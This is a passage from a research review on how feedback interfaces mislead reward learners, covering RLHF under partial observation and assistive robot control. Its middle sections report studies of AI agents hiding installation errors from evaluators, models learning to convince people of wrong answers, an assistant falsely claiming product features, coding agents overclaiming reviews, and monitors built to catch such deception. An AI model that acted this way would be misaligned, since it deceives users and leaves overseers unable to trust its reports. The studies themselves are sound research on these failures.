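Freedman and colleagues suggest that it may be safer to assume a large choice set when in doubt. This makes A2 errors, which were slightly helpful on average, more likely and B3 errors less likely.

The peanut shopper is a counterexample to Freedman and colleagues' claim that a B2 error cannot make a person's choice look like the worst one possible. They argue that the learner's set also contains the options the person rejected, but this requires the person to have had at least two options, and the shopper had only one. The learner's set contained that option, the flashy pack, plus the better pack the shopper missed, which makes this a B2 error. A value-minded shopper who bought the flashy pack therefore made the worst choice in the learner's set, and the learner came to believe the opposite of the truth. Enlarging the set further may not help. If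 the learner adds "buy nothing" as a third option and both types of shopper value it equally, that belief still rises to 88%.

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) give the opposite advice in *I Know What You Meant*. They imagine someone using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. The person wants the cup upright, but the best they can do is spill three-quarters of the coffee. Suppose the learner initially thinks they are equally likely to want to keep the coffee or spill it, with reward equal to the share kept or spilled and β = 2. If it assumes they could have spilled 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, its belief that they want to spill the coffee rises to 73%. If it assumes they could only have spilled 75% or 100%, its belief that they want to keep the coffee rises to 62%.

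Jonnavittula and Losey proved that, if people always choose their best option, a learner that assumes they had more options than they did can become certain of the wrong reward function, while one that assumes they had fewer at worst learns nothing. The second learner never rules out the true reward function, because the best of a person's real options is also the best of any subset of those options that includes it.

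Their method builds a small choice set from the demonstrations themselves. It adds versions with random slips, fewer joystick inputs, or steadier inputs, since anyone who managed the original could presumably have managed these too. Ten students tried to teach a robot arm three tasks with a two-axis joystick, under conditions that kept them from demonstrating what they wanted. The new method estimated the intended reward more accurately than one that assumed people could demonstrate any motion. The study was small, and the controls were bound to interfere with the tasks it used.

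The two papers also differ on the learner's confidence. Jonnavittula and Losey's proof implies that assuming too many options makes a learner overconfident, but in Freedman and colleagues' simulations the A2 learners were underconfident on average. This may be partly because the proof assumes that the learner expects perfectly reliable choices.

For interface limitations, the case for a smaller set seems stronger, because Freedman and colleagues' advice relies partly on the good results for A2, where the person had access to the best option, and a limited device often takes that option away. But a small set wastes information when people did have the alternatives. If the shopper saw both packs and still chose the flashy one, a learner that assumes they saw only one learns nothing from the choice. A designer who drops options that people rejected but keeps ones they lacked creates a B3 error.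 Designers can check which buttons a screen had or which motions a joystick allowed, but finding out what a person noticed takes separate tests.

### What evaluators could not see

People can also have every option they need and still give misleading feedback because the interface hides part of what happened. In Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments, one simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), it instead learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp to evaluators watching on camera. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. The evaluators wanted the same thing before and after the change, so their approval of the fake grasp came from the interface.

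The learner treated each click as a judgment of what the robot did, but the evaluators were judging what they believed it did. Modeling accidental clicks would not have corrected this grounding error, because the evaluators clicked the button they meant to click.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns in this situation. Let s be everything that happened, O(s) the part that the evaluator saw, and G the total reward. After seeing O(s), the evaluator has a belief B about what happened, which assigns a probability to each possible course of events s′. If the learner assumes that the evaluator saw everything, then with unlimited comparisons it learns, up to a constant,

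$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(s))}\left[G(s')\right]$$

This is how good the events looked to the evaluator, which may differ from how good they were.

The main example is an AI agent that installs software while the evaluator sees only a log. After installing graphics drivers, the agent can stop or try to install a second package called CUDA. If it tries, it can log any errors or use a command that hides them. The drivers are worth 1 point and a successful CUDA installation another 10. A failed installation subtracts 5 points, and hiding the failure subtracts 1 more. When the log mentions only the drivers, the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure.

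Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and an evaluator who sees a log showing only the driver installation thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there or hid a failed CUDA installation. The evaluator values that log at −2, the average of 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure. A visible failure is worth −4, so hiding it makes the result look better.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True average reward | Average reward as the evaluator sees it |
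|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries to install CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF with this evaluator trains the agent to hide errors unless the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure above 83%. But a suspicious evaluator can also train the agent to attempt an installation it should skip. If CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. An evaluator who is 90% sure that a drivers-only log conceals a failure values stopping at −4.4 and a fully logged attempt at −2.5, so training favors an attempt that will probably fail.

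Lang and colleagues call the hidden errors *deceptive inflation*, in which the agent looks better because the evaluator overestimates it more. They call the needless attempt *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up real reward and the evaluator underestimates the agent less. Neither definition depends on what the agent intends. They proved that if RLHF favors a suboptimal policy over an optimal one, the favored policy must show at least one of these problems relative to the optimal policy. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator.

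Hiding errors is also what *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) calls an observation-interfering action, one that leaves the human less informed than another available action would.

### When the true reward is still recoverable

Standard RLHF assumes that evaluators saw everything. Lang and colleagues also asked how much a learner could recover if it knew exactly what the evaluator believed after each observation. Write these beliefs as a matrix **B**, with a row for each observation and a column for each course of events. Let **Γ** be the matrix that converts rewards for individual states into total rewards for courses of events. With unlimited comparisons, the feedback determines the total reward, up to a constant, exactly when

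$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma} = \{0\}$$

The left-hand side contains every change to the total rewards that some reward function could produce but that would not affect the evaluator's feedback, because the change averages to zero under their beliefs for every observation. If it contains any change other than zero, no amount of feedback can rule that change out.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors, so the feedback reveals only the average value of the two cases. A reward function that greatly favors successful installations with the command, and penalizes those without it enough to keep the average the same, fits the feedback perfectly. An agent trained on that function would hide errors even though the learner had modeled the evaluator's beliefs correctly.

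In a second example, the agent can install the NumPy package. A successful installation doesn't appear in the log unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which the evaluator dislikes. If NumPy isn't in the log, the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent installed it quietly or skipped it. The feedback still determines the total reward, because any change to the rewards that cancels out across these two possibilities would also change the value of another course of events that the evaluator can recognize from its log.

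Lang and colleagues tested both examples with simulated evaluators, using two settings for each. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a learner given the evaluator's beliefs found it in three of the four cases. It failed in the CUDA setting in the table, where the agent still hid errors. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback left the reward ambiguous in that case too.

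Lang and colleagues proved that when the feedback determines the total reward, small errors in the learner's model of these beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Specifying the beliefs at all is harder, since nobody assigns probabilities to every possible history of a computer system.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an evaluator's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the robot grasped the ball. If the learner knows that the evaluator thought the robot's hand had grasped the ball when it was only hovering in front of the camera, it can credit the approval to grasping rather than hovering. The reward can be recovered if the evaluator's beliefs across all observations linearly span every combination of features that can occur. Nobody has a complete list of the features people care about, so they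 propose using the internal representations of large AI models to build a broader model that could stand in for the true one. This proposal is theoretical and untested.

People can also hold false beliefs about what happens after a clip ends. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) simulated two people with the same goal, one of whom wrongly believed that the robot could move through walls. The learning algorithm modeled people as judging a clip by the reward in it plus the value they expect to follow, and it recovered the same reward function from both. This result depends on the simulated people choosing exactly as the algorithm modeled them.

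### Hidden errors and outcomes in language models

People evaluating language models can miss errors even when the whole answer is on the screen. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people between three and ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. RLHF made the models better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems. A time limit is part of the feedback channel, but people might have missed some of these errors even with unlimited time.

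Evaluators also usually rate advice before anyone knows how it turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on feedback from a language model that played the customer. When the customer gave feedback right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell. The assistant learned, for example, to claim that a television had 8K resolution when it did not. Liang and colleagues trained another assistant on feedback that the customer gave after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase.

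They then tested both kinds of assistant with 200 people. Right after the conversation, people rated them almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the one trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the other. Once people learned whether the product met their needs, the first assistant's rating fell to 2.65, while the other's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first and 23% for the other. A developer who saw only the immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant.

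The evidence on citations is less clear. *Search Arena* (2025) found that users of AI search tools preferred answers with more citations, and that irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as ones that supported the claim (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). This suggests that people respond to the presence of a citation without checking it. But *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 12,249 comparisons by researchers who had access to the cited sources, and found that these researchers preferred fewer citations from a wider range of sources. Access to the sources may explain the difference, but the researchers also had more expertise and were judging answers to scientific questions, so comparing the two studies does not isolate the effect of the interface.

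The gap between what happened and what people see is especially wide for coding agents, which may work for hours and then deliver a short report. Developers often rely on that report to decide what to check, as *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve recent models to review sets of files and compared their reports with records of which files they had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, it either claimed to have reviewed everything or did not mention the unopened files, so an evaluator who read only the report would not know the review was incomplete. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate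 of agents that opened every file. The study does not show that human feedback caused the misleading reports.

One remedy is to have another model read the full record. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a monitor to look for deception in everything the agent did. A separate verifier checks the monitor's claims, and the agent loses reward for each claim the verifier confirms. They prove that if the verifier's errors are small enough and the penalty is large enough, the agent does best by not deceiving. In tests with small language models, the method beat the strongest alternatives by 26.0% at reducing deception. This kind of monitor can catch a hidden error message or an unopened file, because both appear in the agent's record, but it could not catch a recommendation that turns out badly a month later, because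 the record ends before then.

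## Working out the intended command from the measured one

With control devices, researchers can measure the gap between intended and recorded input instead of assuming its size. For example, they can put the words "soft puff" on a screen, ask someone to blow softly into a device, and compare the request with what the device recorded. They can't do the same for a labeler choosing between two chatbot answers, because nobody else knows which one the labeler meant to pick.

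### Sip-and-puff devices and control modes

A sip-and-puff device is a straw connected to a pressure sensor. People who cannot use their hands can operate a wheelchair or a robot arm with it by inhaling (a sip) or exhaling (a puff). The device also distinguishes hard breaths from soft ones, using thresholds that a helper or technician sets for each user, so the user has four signals.

A robot arm's hand can move along three axes and rotate around three. Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation*, explain that someone with a one-dimensional device must therefore switch between six *control modes*, each of which connects the device to one kind of movement. To move a cup diagonally, the user has to move it along one axis, switch modes, and move it along another. A learner that ignored this limitation might conclude that the person prefers the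 stepped path to a diagonal one.

Nejati Javaremi and Argall asked 20 people, eight of them with spinal cord injuries, to use a robot arm for everyday tasks such as stacking a cup or unscrewing a jar. Participants used a three-axis joystick, a sip-and-puff device and a head array (a headrest with switches in it). The device strongly affected how often people sent commands, how often they switched modes and how smooth their input was. Spinal cord injury made little difference to these measures, except for how often people sent commands with the joystick.

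*Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall, 2020) describes a pilot study that comes closer to isolating the cause. The researchers made the joystick and head array control movement in the same way as the sip-and-puff device. Usage patterns then became similar across all three devices, and people performed worse with the joystick and head array than before. The tasks had not changed, so these changes are an interface artifact, and they came more from the rule linking inputs to movements than from the difference between breathing and using a hand.

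### From task to recorded breath

In *shared control*, software helps a person steer a machine. Gopinath and colleagues object that such software usually takes the recorded command as what the person meant. Their model separates three things:

- The *task action* a is what the user wants next, such as moving forward or switching modes.
- The *intended physical input* φᵢ is the breath the user tries to produce, such as a soft puff.
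- The *measured physical input* φₘ is the breath the device records.

The user may misremember which breath performs which action, and p(φᵢ | a) models this error. The user may also produce the breath incorrectly, or the device may misread it. The *distortion model* p(φₘ | φᵢ) covers these last two errors with a table of how often each intended breath is recorded as each possible breath.

The software observes only φₘ and wants to know a. By Bayes' rule,

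$$p(a \mid \phi_m) \propto p(a) \sum_{\phi_i} p(\phi_m \mid \phi_i)\, p(\phi_i \mid a)$$

For each possible task action, the software goes through every breath the user might have intended. It multiplies the chance that a user who wanted this action would try that breath by the chance that the breath would be recorded as φₘ, and adds up the products. It then multiplies the sum by p(a), the probability of the action before the breath arrived, and rescales the results so that the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1. This assumes that the chance of distortion depends only on the intended breath, not on the action the user wanted.

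Two calibration tasks filled in the tables for each user. In one, participants first learned which breath performs which action. They then saw an action on the screen and had five seconds to select the matching breath. Their errors gave p(φᵢ | a). In the other, they saw the name of a breath and had five seconds to produce it through the device, which gave the distortion table.

A distortion table has the same form as Dawid and Skene's confusion matrices, but here the researchers know the true label because they told the person which command to give. The table's main weakness is that people produce the calibration breaths one at a time, on request. Gopinath and colleagues list fatigue, stress and saliva in the straw among the causes of unintended commands, and all three could get worse during a long task.

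### When to overrule the user

Suppose a soft puff moves a robot forward, a hard puff switches modes, and the user knows this. The device records 20% of soft puffs as hard, and records hard puffs correctly 90% of the time. It has just recorded a hard puff. If the software had assigned an 80% probability to a soft puff beforehand, multiplying each puff's prior probability by its chance of being recorded as hard gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for soft and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for hard. The probability that the user intended a soft puff is then 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.18), or 47%.

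The software then finds the most probable task action and the breath that should produce it. If that breath matches the recorded one, the software passes the command through. If they differ, it checks the entropy of the distribution, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one action is certain and one bit when two actions are equally likely. It intervenes only if the entropy is below a preset limit.

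| Expected probability of a soft puff | Probability it was soft, given a recorded hard puff | Entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 47% | 1.00 bits | Hard is more likely, so the command goes through |
| 85% | 56% | 0.99 bits | Soft is more likely, but this is too uncertain to act on |
| 95% | 81% | 0.70 bits | The software may intervene, depending on the limit |

If the user also mixes up the two breaths one time in ten, the probability that they wanted to move forward, given the 80% prior, rises from 47% to 57%. A recorded hard puff is then weaker evidence of what the user wants, so the software relies more on the prior. It will therefore tend to overrule people with unreliable input most readily, even when they meant what they entered.

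### What the correction study found

Gopinath and colleagues tested two ways of intervening. *Filtering* blocks a suspect command. *Correction* replaces it with the software's estimate of the command the user intended.

Ten people used a sip-and-puff device to steer a simulated robot along set paths. They used a separate control mode for each of two directions of movement and for rotation, and had 50 seconds per trial. A third of the 360 trials used filtering, a third used correction and a third gave no help. With correction, people finished fastest, completed significantly more trials and reported a significantly lower workload.

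Average times were longer with filtering than with no help. Gopinath and colleagues suggest that people had to stop and work out the right input when the software kept blocking the wrong one. Without help, they could recover from a mistake by quickly trying again, because two mode switches in one direction had the same effect as one in the other. People still felt that filtering made them more efficient, so their ratings would have misled a designer about its effect on speed.

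Successful trials in both assisted conditions used five mode switches, the minimum possible, while successful trials without help used up to three times as many. But the software was given the correct route in advance, which provided a strong prior for the next action at each step. The experiment did not include a system that enforced the route without modeling the user's breathing, so it does not show how much the personal distortion tables contributed.

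A strong expectation helps only if it is right. Suppose the software assigns a 95% probability to a soft puff, but the user has spotted a shortcut and wants a hard puff one time in five. The software will calculate an 81% chance that a recorded hard puff was meant to be soft. If it changes every recorded hard puff to a soft one, 53% of those changes will be wrong.

### When the goal is unknown

Outside an experiment, the software usually has to work out the goal as well. In Gopinath and colleagues' model, p(a) is an average over the user's possible goals and beliefs, weighted by how likely each one is. If two goals are equally likely, and one calls for a soft puff next and the other for a hard one, the expected probability of a soft puff is 50%. In the example above, there is then only an 18% chance that a recorded hard puff was meant to be soft, and the command goes through. The software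 can do little to correct slips until it has narrowed down the goal, which it has to do from the same distorted commands.

*Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) points out that relying heavily on the assisting software reduces noise but can also suppress a real change in the user's goal. If someone reaching for a cup decides to pick up the phone beside it instead, their first few commands look just like errors.

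Users could quickly correct a robot's wrong guess about their goal if they knew about it. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) observes that they usually cannot see the guess, so they discover that it is wrong only once the robot has moved noticeably off course, and they keep steering unnecessarily when it is right. A learner could misread both the late corrections and the unnecessary steering as information about the user's goal.

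*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) tested several ways of giving users feedback about the robot's inference, and all of them led to significantly fewer changes in the inferred goal than no feedback. The inference software was the same in every condition, so the difference came from how people adjusted their joystick input. The interface's display can therefore change what people enter, even when the input device and the task stay the same.

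### Mistaken beliefs about how a device responds

People can also enter the command they meant and get a result they did not want, because they misjudge how the device responds. In the game Lunar Lander, players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags, and beginners often crash. A learning algorithm that assumes beginners understand the game's physics could infer that they want to crash.

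Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, treat such players as acting sensibly in the world as they imagine it. They call the player's beliefs about what each action does an *internal dynamics model*, written T. It gives the probability, in the player's mind, that action a in situation s will lead to situation s′. The value of an action, as the player sees it, is

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

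Here R is the immediate reward, V(s′) is the value the player expects from then on, and γ discounts that value. The player chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), as in Jeon and colleagues' choice formula. Most methods set T to the real physics and search for the R that best explains the player's actions. Reddy and colleagues give players tasks with a known R and search for the T that best explains the players' actions.

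The software can then help with a task without being given its goal. It takes the player's action, uses T to infer where the player expected to end up, and performs the action that comes closest to that result under the real physics.

The known tasks are necessary because many combinations of beliefs and goals fit the same behavior. Someone who flies into the ground might want to crash, or might be trying to land but underestimating gravity. Knowing the goal rules out the first explanation, but a single task is still not enough. Reddy and colleagues point out that an internal model in which every action leads straight to the target would explain anything a player does on that task. With several targets, the same internal model has to explain attempts to reach all of them.

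Another constraint applies to the beliefs themselves. It assumes that the user expects a result that some available action could produce, and is only wrong about which action produces it. In simulation, this helped when the user confused the controls in the same way everywhere, but its effect was inconsistent when the confusion varied from place to place. A method that learned the reward and the beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than one that learned the beliefs first. This is an example of a general limit on separating what people want from the errors they make.

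When a user's belief was simple and the tasks were known, the method could recover the belief exactly. One simulated user steered an object as if it had no momentum and kept overshooting the target. From 1,000 demonstrations of each of 49 tasks, the method inferred that this user believed the controls set the object's speed, when they really set its acceleration.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander with nine landing sites. The inferred model was a slower version of the game, in which forces are weaker and players have more time to react. With help based on this model, people landed successfully far more often and crashed far less. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. Agreement with "My actions were carried out" rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, a change that was not statistically significant. The participants seem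 to have distinguished what they entered from what they intended.

This does not prove that people believed the game was slower. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that someone might understand the physics perfectly but plan with a simplified version because the full calculation is too hard. Slow reactions could also produce similar behavior. The assistance may work equally well in all these cases, but a designer choosing between more training and a slower game would need to know which case applied.

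Gopinath and colleagues object that this approach attributes every poor command to a false belief. If a user tries to puff softly but often puffs hard, the method could conclude that the user believes hard puffs do what soft puffs do. The two calibration tasks for the sip-and-puff device test the user's knowledge and breathing in different ways, which separates false beliefs from badly executed puffs, whereas recorded commands alone would show only their combined effect.

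### Control modes that reveal more

Software can also choose which inputs to make available. Suppose a robot arm is midway between a mug on its left and another on its right, both at the same height. In the mode for vertical movement, the user's commands don't show which mug they want, but in the mode for sideways movement, their first command makes it fairly clear.

In *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (2020), Gopinath and Argall turned this idea into a score for each control mode. The software simulates movement in both directions along each dimension and predicts how the probability of each goal would change. From its predictions for the near future, it multiplies the probability of the leading goal, the gap between the two highest probabilities, and the sum of the differences between all pairs of probabilities. It then takes a weighted average of this product and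 a measure of how fast the probabilities would diverge if the movement continued.

In the mug example, suppose moving left would change the probabilities from 50% each to 80% and 20%. The short-term product is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.29. Moving up leaves the probabilities equal, and the product is zero.

Eight people tested the system on a robot arm, using a joystick and a head array. They could switch modes themselves or press a button to enter the most revealing mode. With the head array, the button significantly reduced the total number of presses. With the joystick, people switched modes manually less often, but their presses of the button offset the reduction. Completion times did not change significantly. The success rate was 92.5% with the button and 97.9% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

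The study provides only weak evidence that these modes helped the software infer goals. The robot was set to take more control as its confidence about the goal increased, but its average share of control was 0.27 with the button and 0.25 without, a difference that was not significant. Participants also sometimes asked for a revealing mode and left it immediately without entering a command. Gopinath and Argall suggest that these participants may not have understood how their movements would help the robot.

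### Expectations from vision-language models

Recent systems use *vision-language models*, which take in images and text and produce text, to judge what the user's goal is likely to be. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot holding a jar of pasta while someone steers it toward both a laptop and a cooking pot. Even if the jar is closer to the laptop, the person probably wants the pasta in the pot.

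While the user steers, Casper has one model list plausible intents, each a skill paired with an object, such as pouring into the pot. A second model picks the most likely one from recent images and robot movements. Casper runs this step several times in parallel and offers help only if enough answers agree. The robot announces its guess, and the user accepts or rejects it with a key. If the user accepts, the robot carries out the action by itself.

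In a study with 13 able-bodied people, the success rate was 88.9% with Casper and 76.4% when people did all the steering. Two systems that inferred the target from the robot's movement toward objects had success rates of 40.3% and 45.0%. Casper made more false predictions without its check that repeated runs of the model agree. The check can still miss errors, because repeated runs can agree on the same wrong answer, much as labelers who use the same screen can share a bias.

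Casper also assumes that every intent is a skill applied to an object. The researchers acknowledge that this format cannot represent a precise path or a style of movement. A user who wants the robot to carry the jar around the laptop, not over it, can reject Casper's suggestion and steer, but Casper cannot suggest that route.

Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *I See What You Want*, trained a model, VIM, to describe both the operator's current action ("pick up the apple") and the wider mission ("put the apple on the plate"). They scored its descriptions by their similarity to reference descriptions, with 1 being a perfect match. VIM scored 0.82 on missions, compared with 0.55 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.47 for the older GPT-4o. Part of this gap may reflect wording, because only VIM was trained on descriptions from the same dataset. The references are also only indirect records of intent,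 because a language model wrote them from each recording's instructions and opening images. People checked about half of the recordings.

VIM scored 0.78 on missions at the start of an action, before the operator had begun the movement, and 0.85 when the action was almost complete. Most of its performance therefore came from the scene and a list of completed actions rather than from the operator's current movement. This is useful when people do the expected thing, but provides little protection when someone wants something unusual. Jia and colleagues report that VIM lacks calibrated confidence estimates, and in their robot tests the operator had to approve each predicted mission.

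A related approach has the user keep using the joystick and combines their command with a prediction. *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a *vision-language-action model*, which converts camera images and a spoken instruction into robot movements. When the user moves the joystick, Assistron treats the command as a noisy measurement of the movement they intended and the model's predictions as the prior. In a simplified one-dimensional case, suppose the model predicts no sideways movement and the user commands 10 cm to the left. If the two are equally uncertain, the best estimate of the intended movement is 5 cm to the left. If the command has a quarter of the prediction's variance, the estimate is 8 cm.

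Seventeen able-bodied beginners used Assistron to tidy a table. They completed 91.3% of the subtasks, compared with 96.3% using the joystick alone and 13.7% when the model did all the steering from spoken instructions. With Assistron, they had to give input only 56.5% of the time. They reported less mental and physical effort than with the joystick alone, but they trusted Assistron less.

Assistron's noise model centers the recorded command on the intended one, so it treats errors as equally likely in every direction. It has no distortion table, and it would count a steady leftward drift in the joystick as intended. Song and colleagues also warn that the user and the model can conflict when the user wants a movement to which the model assigns a very low probability. They suggest detecting such cases and returning full control to the user.

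## Traces of the teleoperation rig in robot demonstrations

Software that corrects individual commands cannot help when an operator intends every command but would have moved differently with another device. Someone steering a robot arm through a headset may move it slowly toward a cup because they cannot judge the distance. They intend each small movement, but they don't want the robot to keep approaching cups this slowly.

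*Imitation learning* trains a *policy* to reproduce recorded demonstrations. The policy is a program that turns camera images and sensor readings into the robot's next movements. In the simplest version, training reduces the difference between the policy's movement and the operator's at each moment of the recording. If the robot takes 20 commands a second and the operator moved the gripper 1 cm per command, the policy learns to move at 20 cm per second. If the operator stopped for two seconds to find a better view, the recording contains 40 examples that train the policy to stay still. This kind of training has no reward function and no noise model, so it cannot treat the speed or the pause as an error.

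Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, write the recorded situation s and action a as

$$(s,a) \sim \phi_x(\pi_H(s), \rho)$$

Here π_H is what the person would do in situation s, ρ describes how the world responds, and φₓ is the change that device x makes to the action before it is recorded. Joystick-style controllers make straight lines easy, so recordings made with them probably contain more straight lines than people would otherwise choose. *A System for Imitation Learning of Contact-Rich Bimanual Manipulation Policies* (2022) compared a SpaceMouse, a knob that the operator pushes and twists, with guiding the robots by hand. Hand guidance gave smoother motion, shorter paths and fewer adjustments just before the final insertion.

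### How much the rig slows people down

*DexDirect* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on pace. Ten people did five tasks with the same robot arm and hand, and only the way they moved the arm changed. They pulled it by a handle on its wrist, moved a tracked phone, or moved their own arm in front of a camera. On every rig, they had a fixed time to complete as many repetitions as they could, so they had the same reason to hurry.

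| Average seconds per successful attempt | Handle | Phone | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling out a Jenga block | 10.5 | 49.8 | 35.5 |
| Unplugging a USB connector | 5.9 | 10.4 | 17.8 |
| Turning a tray and moving a cube | 8.4 | 22.0 | 47.1 |
| Erasing a word from a whiteboard | 13.9 | 39.1 | No successes |
| Typing three letters | 6.6 | 17.5 | No successes |

The handle was between 1.8 and 5.6 times as fast as the other rigs. The rigs also differed in which tasks they slowed most, so no single correction factor would convert phone recordings into handle recordings. The study does not separate the possible causes, which include delay, the lack of touch, and the effort of translating one's own movements into the robot's.

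### Speeding up slow demonstrations

In *DemoSpeedup*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) assume that imitation-trained robots are slow mainly because their demonstrators were slow. They observed that even operators with over 100 hours of practice struggled to move robot arms as fluently as their own hands. They attribute this to blocked views, the lack of touch feedback, equipment delays and the differences between human and robot arms, all of which are limitations of the interface.

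Speeding up everything equally could ruin the parts of a task that need precision. To find those parts, Guo and colleagues first train an ordinary policy on the original recordings and use it only for measurement. For each frame, they sample many actions from this *proxy policy* and compute their entropy. Entropy is high when the gripper is crossing empty space, because operators have many reasonable options, and low when someone is lining up chopsticks with a narrow gap in a box, because there are few. They then cluster the low-entropy frames into precise stretches.

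For most tasks, the method keeps every fourth action in the casual stretches and every second action in the precise ones, then trains a new policy on these actions and runs it at the original rate. Even the precise stretches therefore run at about twice the operator's speed.

On 11 simulated tasks, with a common type of policy called ACT, average success rose from 77% to 82% and the robot worked 2.1 times as fast. Skipping every other action of the original policy at run time made the robot only 1.7 times as fast and cut success to 69%. On a real robot, the time to put a pen in a cup fell from 19.5 to 8.3 seconds, and successes rose from 16 to 24 out of 30. With a conveyor belt running at double speed, the original policy scanned and packed the bag in 2 of 30 trials, and the accelerated policy did so in 16. With a second type of policy, however, successes at the conveyor's normal speed fell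 from 28 to 25 out of 30.

These results support the premise, because success should have fallen if the tasks had needed the slowness that was removed. Much of the slowness could also be removed without first identifying the stretches that required precision. In a simulated task of passing a cube between two arms, keeping every second action throughout raised ACT's success from 72% to 80%. The entropy measure mattered at higher speeds, where keeping every third action cut success to 47%, while DemoSpeedup reached 81% in slightly less time.

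But entropy is an imperfect guide to intent, because a rig can change how much demonstrations vary. A joystick that moves along one axis at a time pushes everyone onto the same stepped path, which looks as if people were being careful. A poor view of depth can have the opposite effect and scatter people's movements near the object, where precision matters most. Entropy also doesn't show how much faster a stretch could go. Guo and colleagues set the speed-up rates by hand because operators differ in how slowly they work.

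Li, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit*, attribute the failure of accelerated policies to the controller's limit on movement per command, and dispute that the cause is speeding up the delicate parts. In the four simulated tasks they studied, operators used only a third to two-thirds of the movement allowed per command, and they were about as slow far from the object as near it. The limit was 5 cm per command. If an operator moved 3 cm and then another 3 cm, merging the two steps produces a command for 6 cm. The controller moves the robot only 5 cm, so it ends up somewhere the policy did not learn to expect.

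Their alternative merges consecutive commands only while the total stays within the limit. On a task of moving a can, merging at most two commands at a time kept success at 96%, compared with 60% when every pair was merged. The speed gain was smaller, with the merged recordings only 1.25 times as fast as the originals. In the same simulations, speeding up the high-entropy half, as DemoSpeedup does, worked worse than speeding up the low-entropy half, because high entropy marked fast stretches that could not be sped up further without exceeding the limit. Merging up to the limit speeds up any motion the operator kept below it, whether the rig or the operator's caution made that motion slow.

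### Borrowing the pace of a faster device

*Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) takes the pace from people who used a different device. The slow demonstrations come from DROID, a collection of about 75,000 recorded by teleoperation, and the fast ones come from FastUMI-100K, in which people moved a gripper by hand with no robot arm attached. The two collections don't contain the same movements, so the researchers could not copy the timing directly from one to the other.

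Instead, they trained a model to predict how fast people move along a given path. The model takes a 32 cm stretch of the path, images from the wrist camera, the task instruction and a label for the type of device, and predicts a distribution over speeds for every 2 cm. On held-out demonstrations, its median prediction explained 94% of the variation in speed within a DROID episode and 92% within a handheld one.

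To retime a teleoperated demonstration, they ask the model how fast a handheld demonstrator would have followed the same path. Switching the label isn't enough, because the images also reveal which device the demonstrator used. They therefore hid the images in half of the training examples, so that the model could also predict speed without them. If f is the model's raw score for each possible speed and I the images, the retimed score is

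$$\tilde{f} = f(\text{teleoperated}, I) + \lambda\,[\,f(\text{handheld}, \text{no images}) - f(\text{teleoperated}, \text{no images})\,]$$

The term in brackets estimates how changing the device affects the pace, and λ sets how strongly to apply that estimate. The path stays the same, and pauses take no time on the new clock. When the two devices have different grippers, the gripper keeps its original opening and closing speed, because its own mechanism sets that speed.

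The resulting speedup was greater near grasps and releases. The arm's median speed rose by a factor of 1.57 when it was 2 to 4 cm from a grasp or release, but by only 1.28 when it was far from one. Teleoperators had slowed to 45% of their cruising speed at 2 to 4 cm, while handheld demonstrators had slowed only to 67%. Li, Liu and Zhao found no such concentration around grasps and releases in their recordings. Both findings may be right, since the rigs and tasks differed.

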